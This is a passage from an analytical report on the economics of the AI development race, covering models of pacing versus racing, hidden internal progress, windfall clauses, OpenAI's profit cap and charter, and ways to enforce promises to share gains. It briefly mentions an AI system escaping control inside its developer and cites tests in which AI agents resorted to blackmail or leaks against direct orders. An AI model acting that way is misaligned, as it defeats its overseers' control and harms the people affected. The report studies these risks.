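As in the Armstrong model, giving the loser a share of the prize reduces the risk much more when the share is large. But a large enough share makes the race perfectly safe in the Armstrong model, whereas here the chance of catastrophe stays at 12%, twice the level under a common rule, even when the loser does as well as the winner. The remaining excess risk comes from the hazard externality, which sharing the prize does not remove.

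### Two companies that can see each other

The labs in Gan's model can't reward a rival for slowing down or respond when it speeds up. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can. At every moment, each company chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (a race), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. The state of the game consists of the two capabilities and the threshold.

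Neither company faces a risk of catastrophe until the more capable one passes the threshold. Beyond that point, both face a risk, which may grow as the leader moves further above the threshold. A catastrophe permanently ends both companies' profits. Until then, a company with capability A, facing a rival with capability B, earns profits proportional to e^(αA − βB). Racing adds α to the growth rate of its profits, and a racing rival subtracts a smaller amount, β.

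In an invented example, safety advances at half of racing speed, α is 40% a year, β is 20% a year, and the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. Two companies that pace move together at half speed, exactly on the threshold. If both race instead, each company's profits grow faster by half of (40 − 20), or 10 percentage points a year. Racing together is therefore worth it to them if the hazard is below 10% a year.

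If a leader's rival will race whatever happens, the rival's progress reduces the leader's profits by the same amount whether or not the leader races. Racing therefore adds half of 40, or 20 percentage points a year, to the growth of the leader's own profits. The leader will keep racing unless the hazard is above 20%.

| Hazard per year in the example | General condition | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
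| Below 10% | Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing |
| 10% to 20% | Between the two limits | Racing or pacing |
| Above 20% | Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing |

If the hazard grows with distance, a weighted average of the hazard over a race replaces the flat rate. Fudenberg and Koh call this average the effective hazard.

The middle row is the assurance game from the start of the report. With a hazard of 15% and a discount rate of 30% a year, pacing is worth five times current annual profits to each company, and racing is worth four times. Neither company can gain by cheating, because the other would see it at once and race too, leaving the cheater with no lead and a payoff of four instead of five.

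When the hazard is low, racing makes both companies richer than pacing would, even after they allow for the risk to their own profits, so they would choose to race even if they could sign a binding contract. A hazard of 8% a year would alarm almost anyone outside the companies, but the only harm in this model is the end of the companies' profits, so the public's losses don't affect the pace. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies took some of those losses into account.

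Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain because companies give up less growth by staying within the threshold. A lower hazard makes pacing harder to sustain, and sometimes impossible, so safer technology can backfire here, as it did in Stafford and colleagues' model.

### Why the laggard races while the leader waits

When one company is ahead in the pacing equilibrium, the laggard races until it catches up. Only the more capable company's position affects the hazard, so the laggard adds no danger by hurrying. Development has no direct cost in the model, and every step raises the laggard's profits. A slow laggard would also keep the leader waiting longer, and the leader might then decide not to wait.

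The leader gives up its advantage to get a safe future. If it is on the threshold, it may pace there until the laggard catches up, after which both pace. If it is somewhat above, it may pause, or race a little further and then pause. It slows down only if it expects the laggard to stop racing after catching up. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader facing a rival that would race forever gets about 1.5% less from pacing until the rival catches up than from racing straight away, which is enough to rule out slowing down.

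Companies are also unwilling to pause if safety is too far behind. In the invented example with a 15% hazard, two equally advanced companies above the threshold would pause for up to about a year to let safety catch up. If it took longer, they would keep racing forever, because they would face the hazard throughout the pause while their profits didn't grow. In this model, a pause is easiest to sustain early, before capabilities have moved far beyond what anyone knows how to make safe.

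Fudenberg and Koh's model assumes that a laggard can speed up without adding danger, but a real laggard can release a dangerous system of its own. If laggards add to the danger, a leader that waits for one to catch up gains less safety than the model implies.

### When rivalry helps restraint

Surprisingly, companies can sustain pacing in more cases when β, the rate at which a rival's progress cuts a company's profits, is higher. In the example, raising β from 20% to 30% lowers the minimum hazard at which companies can sustain pacing from 10% to 5% a year. Rivals that hurt each other more gain less from racing together, so they have more to gain from pacing. The upper limit, below which racing can still persist, stays at 20%, because a rival that races regardless does the same damage whether or not the company races too.

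This appears to contradict Gan, who argues that labs hurry mainly because they compete for customers. In Gan's model, a lab can take business from its rivals by moving faster, and they never respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals respond at once, so a company that speeds up takes no business from them and only starts a race. The effect of protecting companies that fall behind could therefore depend on how quickly rivals see what the others are doing. Protection should slow the race if companies can't see each other's progress, but it could make racing together more attractive if they see everything.

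This model does not show that compensating losers backfires. The comparison between β and the loser's share is not exact, because β measures losses during the competition and the loser's share measures what remains after it. A lower β also makes the two companies richer in total, whereas a payment from winner to loser only moves money between them.

### Hidden progress

Companies often use new AI systems internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh add this to their model by making progress visible only after a fixed delay, when a system is deployed. A company can then race in secret while its rival keeps to the agreed pace. Once the rival notices and starts to race, it can't catch up because neither company can go faster than full speed, so the lead lasts as long as the race does.

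A longer delay creates a bigger lead and makes cheating more tempting. In the invented example, pacing holds with a delay of up to about three years when the hazard is 15% a year, but only about six months when it is 11%. Below 10%, pacing is impossible whatever the delay. Above 20%, it holds however long the delay is, because the danger alone is enough to hold companies back.

Here a higher β works against restraint because it makes a lead more valuable. When a company has a secret lead, its rival's lower capability takes less away from the company's profits. If β were zero, hiding progress would gain the company nothing. But a higher β also makes the race that follows discovery more damaging, so it can either increase or reduce the overall temptation to cheat.

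Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance through an outside evaluator such as METR working inside the company. Their model probably understates the problem because it assumes that an AI system creates no danger until its release, though a system could escape control inside the company that built it. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds that the time available to respond to a secret advance shrinks during a pause. Compute keeps growing, so a cheater needs less and less time to reach the frontier where everyone else has stopped.

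*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a companion model, assumes that a company that stops developing AI cannot start again, because rebuilding its teams and infrastructure would cost too much. If companies are very slow to notice that a rival has stopped, racing forever becomes self-enforcing and a catastrophe is certain. A company that stopped would give up its future growth while its rival, unaware, kept creating danger.

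Faster detection eventually solves this, but it also makes waiting more attractive. Each company would prefer to stop only after confirming that the other has stopped, and faster detection shortens that wait. When companies also suspect that a rival might never stop, a modest improvement in monitoring can eliminate an equilibrium in which both stop early, before further improvement restores it.

### One company slowing alone

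Fudenberg and Koh recount that at Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he answered "I think so". Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. Neither offered to go first, and a possible reason is in Gan's figures for what happens when one of three labs cuts its research share and the other two choose their best response.

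| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three did the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

Cutting the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 57% is a large gain for the world, and a lab that cared mainly about survival might well do it. But a lab that cares about its own value would be worse off. By Gan's formulas, if one lab nearly stops, its chance of winning the prize falls from a third to about 1%. Even though catastrophe is less likely, that lab's expected value drops by about a fifth, while each rival's expected value more than doubles.

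The rivals in this table slow down, but rivals do not always do so. When one lab slows down, each of the others has a better chance of winning. That gives them more to lose in a catastrophe, which favours caution, but it also puts the prize closer, which favours speed. Gan shows that a small slowdown by one of N labs slows the rivals if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times the business that every lab keeps, and speeds them up if it is worth less. With three labs, the threshold is a prize worth three times that business, so a loser keeps a quarter of what the winner has. If losers keep more than a quarter, labs race less hard overall but respond to a rival's small slowdown by going slightly faster.

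Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more hopeful about a firm slowing down first. In their model, firms compete to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work, and divide limited resources between speed and safety. According to a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the three work, if a firm commits to more safety and a slower pace and its competitors believe the commitment, they should slow down as well, and all of them can end up better off. This benefit arises only in some circumstances.

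Part of the disagreement comes from what a slower company does with the resources it frees. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, those resources go into safety. Gan fixes safety research at 5% of compute, so a lab that slows down uses the freed compute to serve customers, and its restraint reduces danger only by gaining time. A company that moved its researchers from capabilities to safety would be closer to the first model, which is the more hopeful one.

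It also matters which labs create the danger. In Gan's model, every lab adds to the hazard, so any lab that slows down removes part of it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the hazard depends only on the leading company. If two companies are level and only one slows down, the hazard stays the same, and slowing down can help only by changing what the rival does next. A leader that slows first lowers the hazard for as long as it stays ahead, but a laggard that slows first does nothing for safety and makes the leader wait longer.

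The danger from rivals can also keep companies in a race they expect to be bad for them. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that with enough competitors, firms race even when achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains in UChicago Harris's account that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) extends this logic with a model in which a catastrophe harms every player equally. The harm therefore cancels out of each player's decision about when to deploy, so even a much worse catastrophe would not deter anyone.

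In Gan's model, the harm from a catastrophe affects a lab's choice of pace, because slowing down makes a catastrophe less likely. Bigger stakes will therefore restrain a company only if it thinks its own pace changes the odds. A company convinced that a rival will soon build the same system, just as dangerously, has no such reason to slow down, however much it fears the result.

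## Sharing the winner's gains with losing companies

A company that slows down alone gives up most of its chance of winning. It would lose less if its rivals had already promised to share whatever they won. Because such a promise reduces both the winner's gains and the losers' losses, it makes a month's head start worth less to every company. The companies would have to agree in advance on what triggers a payment, how much the winner pays and who gets the money.

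### Pooling half the prize

Gan does not model this kind of agreement, so the example below is a new calculation using Gan's racing condition, V = Nr + k(N − 1)p. Three labs each have a business worth 1 and compete for a prize worth 3, so the prize is half of the industry's total value of 6. The labs agree that the winner will split half the prize equally among all three.

| | Winner has | Each loser has | Prize's share of the total (p) |
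|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 4 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Half the prize pooled | 3 | 1.5 | 0.25 |

The winner pays in 1.5 and gets 0.5 back. The industry is still worth 6, but the winner finishes 1.5 ahead of a loser instead of 3. With the discount rate and k unchanged, the right-hand side of the racing condition falls from 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%, to 0.75% + 3.75%, or 4.5%. Labs therefore settle at a slower pace, where a further month of delay by everyone would remove about half as much hazard as before.

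The formula multiplies k by p, so halving p, the prize's share, has the same effect as halving k. Gan calculates the effect of halving k, which makes the contest "half as decisive": the takeoff lasts 29.4 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. Each lab still expects a third of the industry's value on average, but its chance of surviving to collect it roughly doubles, so all three labs should want to sign an agreement to share the gains.

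Sharing would do much less in a less dangerous world. When Gan assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the racing condition is only 1.7%. Most of what remains after subtracting 0.75% comes from the prize, so pooling half the prize would lower the condition to about 1.2%.

### The windfall clause

The best-known proposal for sharing the winner's gains would send the money to good causes instead of rivals. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) suggests that AI companies sign a contract to donate part of their profits if those profits ever become enormous. The payment would depend on a company's yearly pre-tax profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The paper's rates are illustrative.

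| Profit as a share of gross world product | Share of the profit in this band that the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

The bands work like those of an income tax. A company whose profit equals 2% of gross world product pays nothing on the first 0.1 percentage points, 1% on the next 0.9 points and 20% on the last point, or about 10% of its profit in total. In an example set in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion, a company with a profit of $5 trillion owes $488 billion. Apple's profit in 2018 was about 0.06% of gross world product, and O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that would have reached the 20% band.

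The promise costs a company little when it is made because the trigger is so remote. O'Keefe and colleagues imagined a company that in 2019 had a 1% chance of earning that $5 trillion a year from 2060. Discounted at 10% a year, its promise would have cost about $650 million in 2010 dollars, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. In return, the company could hope for goodwill, easier recruitment and less risk that a government would seize its profits. They warned that a company with a clear prospect of a windfall would be less willing to sign. The promise is presumably more expensive now, given the valuations at which Anthropic and OpenAI plan to go public.

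The clause was designed to spread wealth and help people who lose their jobs, and these rates would do little to slow a race. If the winner in the example above gave 10% of the prize to charity, Gan's model would put the chance of catastrophe at about 73% instead of 75%. Competition for ordinary commercial leadership would hardly change, because the clause takes almost nothing from profits below 1% of gross world product. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* makes a similar complaint about fairness, that the clause takes effect only after AI has concentrated wealth to an extreme degree.

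### Money for rivals and money for charity

A larger donation would slow the race more, but still less than the same payment to rivals, because paying rivals makes losing more bearable as well as making winning less attractive. Suppose the winner gives half the prize to charities that none of the labs cares about. The winner is left with 2.5 and each loser with 1, so a loser has 40% as much as the winner, compared with 50% under the pool and 25% with no agreement. With the donation, the prize makes up a third of what the labs keep, the racing condition is about 5.8%, and the chance of catastrophe is roughly 60%, compared with 49% for the pool.

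*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies donations in the Armstrong model, where each company chooses how careful to be. The winner donates a fixed share of the prize. A donated dollar is worth the same to every company, whether it won or lost, and that value depends on how much the companies care about the causes. The paper calls the gap between that value and a full dollar "donation enmity". If a company values a donated dollar at 60 cents, its donation enmity is 0.4.

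As in an earlier example, the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, so its safety level without a clause is 0.4. A clause then requires the winner to donate half the prize.

| Value companies place on a donated dollar | Leader's safety level | Chance of catastrophe | Leader expects | Laggard expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clause | 0.40 | 60% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| $1 | 0.80 | 20% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
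| 60 cents | 0.64 | 36% | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| 50 cents | 0.60 | 40% | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 20 cents | 0.48 | 52% | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Nothing | 0.40 | 60% | 0.20 | 0.10 |

In the 60-cent row, the winner keeps 0.5 and gets 0.3 in satisfaction from the donation, for a total of 0.8. The loser gets 0.25 from the half that the winner keeps and the same 0.3 from the donation, for a total of 0.55. Losing is about 31% worse than winning instead of 50% worse, so the leader has less to lose by being more careful.

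The 50-cent row also applies to a pool that two companies split equally, since each gets back half of every dollar paid in. With three companies, each gets back 33 cents. Paying rivals therefore works like donating to a moderately popular cause, except that companies can be sure they will value the money.

In the last row, a donation that no company values has no effect on safety, whereas in Gan's model it helped somewhat. The models differ because the losing companies in Gan's model keep their own businesses, whose value the winner's donation doesn't reduce. In the Armstrong model, a loser's payoff is a fraction of the winner's, so a donation shrinks both payoffs in proportion. Gan's assumption fits a company like Google, which has much other income, better than it fits a start-up whose value depends entirely on AI.

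### When companies would sign

In the 20-cent row, the clause makes the world safer, but neither company would sign it because both expect to gain less with it than without it. Bova and colleagues work out when companies would sign.

If the companies know their positions, the leader does best with the smallest clause that brings it to full safety. In the worked case, when a donated dollar is worth 60 cents to the leader, that clause takes 71% of the prize and raises the leader's expected payoff from 0.40 to 0.71. Some clause benefits the leader as long as a donated dollar is worth more than about 29 cents to it. If the dollar is worth at least 50 cents, any leader that isn't already fully safe can benefit from a clause.

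Companies that sign before they know their positions cannot tailor the clause in this way. To be certain of full safety, they have to pledge the entire prize, which makes winning and losing worth the same. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities spread between 0 and 2, signing is still worthwhile if each company values a donated dollar at about 60 cents or more. With five teams, the race is more dangerous and each team is less likely to win, so the same formula gives a threshold of about 33 cents. At that value, each company would sign even though it values a dollar in a rival's hands at 50 cents and would therefore rather the rival kept the money than donated it.

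Bova and colleagues find that companies rarely want to drop out once they learn who is ahead, because even the leader would still prefer the clause to none, though it might ask for a smaller one. The exception is a leader so far ahead that it would take every precaution anyway, since it would pay for the clause without gaining any safety from it. Whether a company would still honour the promise after winning is a separate problem.

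In the model, the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. Signing first therefore can't hurt a company, but any company can block the agreement by refusing to sign. If the clause bound only some companies, investors might prefer those that would keep all their profits. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest promising non-voting shares instead of cash, so that a company could still sell new investors shares with a prior claim on its profits. They accept that the clause might not be worth having if it unavoidably helped companies that hadn't signed.

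The paper also keeps the Armstrong model's assumption that only the winner can cause a catastrophe. If losers create danger too, a clause would have to make the winner share far more of the prize to have the same effect.

### Control of the fund as a second prize

A donation helps in these models because the winner and the loser value it equally. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* (Larks, 2023) argues that they won't value the donation equally if the winner's managers decide where the money goes.

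Suppose a chief executive owns 10% of the winning company and can therefore spend 10% of its profits. If a clause requires the company to give away half its profits, the executive's own income falls to 5% of the profits, but he or she might also direct the donated half to chosen causes, which could include political ones. An executive who wants influence more than personal wealth may prefer this arrangement, and so would have more reason to race. A rival with opposite politics would have more reason to fear losing. The rival may also lose some income from its own investments if the donated profits would otherwise have gone to ordinary shareholders.

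The model supports this if the two companies value the donation differently. If the clause is the same as in the table, but the winner values a donated dollar at 90 cents and the loser values it at 10, the winner's payoff is 0.95 and the loser's is 0.30. The leader's safety level drops to 0.29 and the chance of catastrophe rises to 71%, which is worse than the 60% with no clause.

A commenter on the essay pointed out that the designs O'Keefe and colleagues sketch pay the money into trusts that the AI developer doesn't control. Larks answered that, as far as he knew, no company had set up a legally binding trust of this kind, and that if one did, its managers would have great influence over the trust's make-up. Board oversight would stop an executive from spending the money on yachts, but probably not from favouring one cause over another. Letting shareholders direct the money in proportion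 to their holdings would remove the executive's advantage, but shareholders who already give to charity could give less of their own money.

O'Keefe and colleagues list further safeguards, such as outside audits, legal duties to beneficiaries and having the public elect the people who spend the money. They also suggest giving companies some say in the spending to encourage them to sign, but this creates the second prize.

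Larks himself proposes the more promising repair, which is for all the companies to name the same beneficiaries in advance, for example by promising equal cash payments to everyone in the world. The winner would then have nothing to decide, so its rivals would have no reason to fear its choices. A pool that pays losing companies by a fixed formula has the same advantage. But Larks thinks paying the investors in every company building advanced AI would probably break antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

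### Owning part of a rival

Companies can also share in each other's success by owning each other's shares. If each of the three labs in the pooling example owned a fifth of each of the other two, the winner's outside shareholders would end up with 3 and each loser's with 1.5, the same as with half the prize pooled. No one would have to define a windfall or set up a fund, and the labs would share modest profits as well as huge ones.

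Existing stakes are much less balanced. Microsoft owned 27% of OpenAI after investing $13.8 billion, according to Fortune (2026). If OpenAI won a prize worth 100, Microsoft's share would be worth 27, so Microsoft has less reason to hurry its own models. But the stake gives OpenAI no claim on Microsoft, so OpenAI would still lose just as much if Microsoft won. The stake also doesn't help companies such as xAI that own no part of OpenAI.

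Microsoft acquired its stake by giving OpenAI money to build with, so the deal that reduced Microsoft's motive to win also helped OpenAI move faster. Swapping existing shares would avoid this, but it would also reduce the companies' motive to compete on price and quality, which is one reason competition authorities would probably object. O'Keefe and colleagues note that even a public fund could attract antitrust scrutiny if it actively managed large stakes in several competing AI companies.

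### OpenAI's profit cap

A profit cap limits how much investors can gain if their company wins. When OpenAI created a commercial arm in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in. Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and OpenAI's nonprofit had the right to everything above the caps.

OpenAI's profit cap was a weak restraint on the race even while it was in place. It applied to only one company, and would have taken effect only after extraordinary success. Any excess would have gone to OpenAI's own nonprofit, so a rival would have benefited only if it valued the nonprofit's work.

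OpenAI removed the caps when it restructured in October 2025. The nonprofit instead received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time, according to *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group campaigning to protect OpenAI's charitable mission. That stake may well be worth more to the public than a claim on profits that might never arrive. But the nonprofit's share is the same however large the profits are, so the other shareholders now keep 74 cents of each extra dollar.

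The nonprofit also received a warrant, a right to additional shares if the value of OpenAI's shares rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The nonprofit can halt the release of an unsafe model, but Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives it a reason to favour speed. Its fund could grow if its directors let the company move faster, and all but one of them also sat on the company's board at the time of the restructuring.

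### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any other "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI governance documents. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. OpenAI left the details to separate agreements, so the Charter doesn't guarantee OpenAI any share of the other project's gains.

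A promise like this could slow a race even without a payment. In the Armstrong model, a laggard that had credibly given up would leave the leader free to take every precaution. The safety condition also rewards a careful leader, since a reckless one would get no help. But OpenAI would have to decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to success, and a company that believes it is the most responsible developer can easily conclude that no rival qualifies.

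The promise survived the restructuring, at least on paper. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had to decide whether to oppose the plan, required the new company to adopt the Charter as the principles for carrying out its mission. Not For Private Gain welcomed this but noted that OpenAI had not written the promise into the company's certificate of incorporation, which the group considered necessary to make the promise legally binding.

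In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive published new principles (Altman, *Our principles*, 2026) that do not mention stepping aside for another project, according to Euronews (2026). By June, OpenAI (2026) said that five new principles, including "Democratization" and "Universal prosperity", guided its work. Publishing new principles doesn't by itself cancel a commitment to two attorneys general, so the Charter may still have some legal force, but a rival deciding how fast to go would be unwise to rely on it. Whether OpenAI would step aside is now a practical question, because Anthropic leads it on at least one prominent index of model capability.

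## Whether a winner would keep its promise to share

A promise to share is most valuable before anyone knows who will win, because it insures each competitor against losing. Once one of them has won, it no longer needs the insurance and would be richer if it kept everything. Rivals can predict this, so they may race as though nobody had promised anything.

The same problem appears in theories of war, where a side that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms, so the declining side may prefer to act while it still can. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026) applies this idea to people bargaining with AI systems that become more capable than they are. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article on international law, applies it to lagging states, which may fear that a leader would break a promise to share once its advantage was large enough.

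### How doubt shrinks the loser's share

Suppose the two evenly matched developers, A and B, each promise before the race to pay the other 40 of the 100 if they win. Each developer first paces or rushes, and then the winner decides whether to pay. If A wins, it keeps 60 by paying and 100 by refusing. The race is over, so B can't punish a refusal by speeding up. If both developers expect the winner to refuse, the promise doesn't change their incentives, and both rush.

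Most promises have some chance of being kept. If both developers think a winner would pay the promised 40 with probability 0.25, the loser's expected payoff is 0.25 × 40, or 10, and the winner's is 100 − 10, or 90.

| Chance of payment 25% | B paces | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 45, 45 | 7, 63 |
| A rushes | 63, 7 | 25, 25 |

Rushing is again the better choice, whatever the other developer does. Pacing becomes better only when the loser can expect about 36, so the developers would have to put the chance of payment at about 90%. A more generous promise doesn't solve this, because if they put it at 25%, even a promise of the entire 100 would be worth only 25.

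Doubt similarly weakens the effect of a promise to share in the Armstrong model. When the leader is ahead by 0.2, a promised payment of 40 that competitors fully trust cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 40%. If they think there is only a 25% chance of being paid, the chance of catastrophe falls only to about 78%.

### What a winner would rather pay than refuse

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself so that backing out is impossible or costly, and calls it credible when others believe it. In the two-stage game, a penalty would have to lower the winner's payoff by more than 40 to deter the winner from breaking its promise to share. If the winner had an even chance of escaping the penalty, the penalty would have to be more than 80.

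In Mohseni's model, a stronger party that cares only about itself prefers paying to refusing only if the share it gives up is less than 1 − θ + γ. Here θ is the fraction of its full output that it could produce without the weaker party, and γ is the damage the weaker party could do if they fell out, as a fraction of the same output.

The model is about humanity and AI, but the same arithmetic applies to a winning developer and its former rivals. If the winner would lose 30% of its output without them, and they could destroy another 15%, it would rather share 40% than refuse. If both figures are 5%, it will refuse to share more than 10%. Mohseni assumes that greater capability reduces both dependence and vulnerability. If so, the winner has less reason to keep its promise as its AI improves.

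A winner might share some of its wealth out of goodwill. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, imagines a future so rich that one person owns 1,000 galaxies and could give everyone alive ten solar systems by donating 0.1% of them. That would be ample for an ordinary person, but a 0.1% share would barely slow a race to develop AI. Bostrom also suspects that such a prospect would seem too unrealistic to reassure rivals beforehand.

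### Contracts and early payment

Within one country, a court could penalise a winner that broke its promise. But escrow, in which a third party holds money until both sides meet the terms, can't hold wealth that doesn't exist yet. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, adds that most common-law countries generally don't let people assign income from a contract nobody has made yet.

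A company can also drop a promise before anyone wins. In May 2025, OpenAI announced that it would abandon its profit cap. *OpenAI can not have money both ways* (Advisor Perspectives, 2025) reports the company's explanation that the cap had suited a world with one dominant developer but not one "of many great AGI companies". Yet a promise to share does the most to slow a race while several companies could still win. A year later, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reported that a jury had rejected Musk's $150 billion lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its original form. That verdict is weak evidence about a contract between rivals, because rivals would have claims of their own.

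Courts also have to remain stronger than the winner. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a speculative case in which the first project to build superintelligence automates more than 99% of the economy and disarms every other military without bloodshed. The project could then choose whether to return any power to others.

Competitors can rely less on a later payment by taking their share early. OpenAI's nonprofit did something similar when it exchanged its claim on profits above the cap for shares in the company. Taylor (2025), the company's chair, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives", and announced an initial $25 billion commitment to health and to protection against AI's risks.

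Bostrom would extend early ownership to rival countries by letting their governments and citizens buy shares in the leading American AI companies, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. Powerful people in many places would then have a personal reason to oppose seizing the companies. He would also place some data centres abroad, where the host countries could take them if the United States broke the bargain. This would raise γ.

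Shareholders' rights still depend on the law of the winner's country. The United States can already cap foreign ownership of sensitive companies or restrict foreign investors' votes, and it could nationalise the companies. *Open Global Investment comparisons and criticisms* notes that property rights aren't strong everywhere, citing China's limits on foreign investment. The essay *On owning galaxies* questions whether property rights would survive superintelligence.

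Bostrom accepts that a rival might keep racing even if it trusted the United States to respect its shares, because Washington could still refuse to sell it the best systems. Dividends would not make up for the resulting loss of security. Chips delivered in advance would be harder to take back, but they would also help the recipient to race.

### Payment in steps

The winner could instead pay its former rivals in instalments, each in return for something it still wants from them. If it owes them 4 units a year and their cooperation is worth 10 units a year to it, it would lose 6 units a year by stopping payment and losing that cooperation. This works until the winner's AI can replace what the rivals supply.

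Forethought considers a version for the United States and China in which both grow in proportion and each retaliates if the other takes too much. This requires that each side can see what the other is doing, that no single violation can be decisive, and that both care enough about the future. Nuclear arms treaties worked similarly. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences so that each side stayed vulnerable to the other.

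Secrecy could defeat this arrangement, because a hidden lead lasts in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If the agreed pace is half of racing speed, racing secretly for six months produces a lead worth three months of full-speed progress. In Gan's takeoff, AI covers the second half of the distance in about three months, so such a lead might decide the outcome.

A deal could also have an expiry date. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know what the continent's resources were worth. But whoever was stronger when an AI deal expired could demand better terms, and both sides might race to be in that position.

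### Enforcers and shared control

No court or police force has power over the great powers, so Forethought asks whether they could build one. The United States and China would together create a military run by AI systems that both had designed and inspected. But any force able to discipline a superpower would be worth capturing. Forethought hopes that AI controllers could be harder to corrupt than human ones, but nobody has tested this. The two powers could also merge some of their functions, as European states did with trade policy and currencies, so that each would lose more by breaking away.

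Power sharing gives others a say in whether the winner pays. Bostrom suggests giving shares with extra votes to countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, and creating a mechanism that lets several parties acting together disable critical AI hardware remotely. A laggard that was one of those parties would have leverage even after losing. But the winner's government could cancel the votes, and the winner could build new hardware without the mechanism.

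### AI systems that carry out the agreement

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes agents that obey their government except when an order would violate a chosen treaty. If that treaty required the winning state to share its gains, and the state relied on such agents to run its economy and army, it might have no one willing to carry out an order to stop paying. The article suggests that this could make promises to share "nearly irrevocable". *AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that institutions built on AGI could pursue fixed goals for millions of years, so such a system might easily last as long as the promise required.

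A country would find it harder to convince a rival in advance that the system was genuine. It could show inspectors one set of agents and use another. AI systems also don't reliably obey the constraints people give them. *Treaty-Following AI* cites tests in which leading agents resorted to blackmail or leaks, often against direct orders. The same technology could make threats as binding as promises, since a country could build AI that retaliates even when doing so no longer benefits it.

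### Early agreements as insurance

Most of these devices need the future winner's consent, which is easier to get while nobody knows who will win. Similarly, a homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a contract before lightning strikes the house, but not afterwards.

In Forethought's example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources. One will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take almost everything, and end up with 10,000 units while the other falls to 1. Both are risk-averse and value every tenfold increase equally. At even odds, each would accept a guaranteed 100 units instead of the gamble, because 100 is halfway between 1 and 10,000 when counted in tenfold steps. A deal could give each 5,000.

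The gain from a deal is what remains of the 10,000 after each side gets the smallest guaranteed amount it would accept.

| Chance that the United States wins | Gain from a deal | Share of all resources |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9,800 | 98% |
| 90% | 6,016 | 60% |
| 95% | 3,688 | 37% |
| 99% | 879 | 9% |

Both countries prefer an even split to the gamble if America's chance of winning is between about 8% and 92%. Waiting to make a deal reduces the gain from it on average. If news is equally likely to move America's chance from 50% to either 90% or 10%, the expected gain falls from 9,800 to 6,016. The favourite may want to hold out for better terms, but the weaker side can offer it a larger share to settle now.

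Without an early deal, the loser ends up with a tenth of what it has today, and one power's values may govern everyone. Individuals also lose the chance to insure themselves. In another of Forethought's examples, a cautious person gives up 30 of the 100 units they would have in a rich future to get 18 instead of 10 in a poor one. The less cautious person who takes the other side of the trade also gains.

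The insurance argument is much weaker for companies whose shareholders spread their money widely. An investor who cares only about the average result values the gamble at 5,000.5 units, slightly more than a guaranteed 5,000. Such investors would need another reason to agree, such as a lower risk of catastrophe.

Whether a country should sign the deal also depends on how much it trusts the other to comply. Suppose it slows down under the deal and falls to 1 unit if the other cheats. By Forethought's measure of value, it should sign only if it thinks the other is more than 54% likely to comply. If it thinks the likelihood is 25%, the deal is worth the same to it as about 8 guaranteed units, compared with 100 for racing. Forethought is more hopeful than not that some mix of mechanisms could make a great-power deal last.

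### The case against binding oneself early

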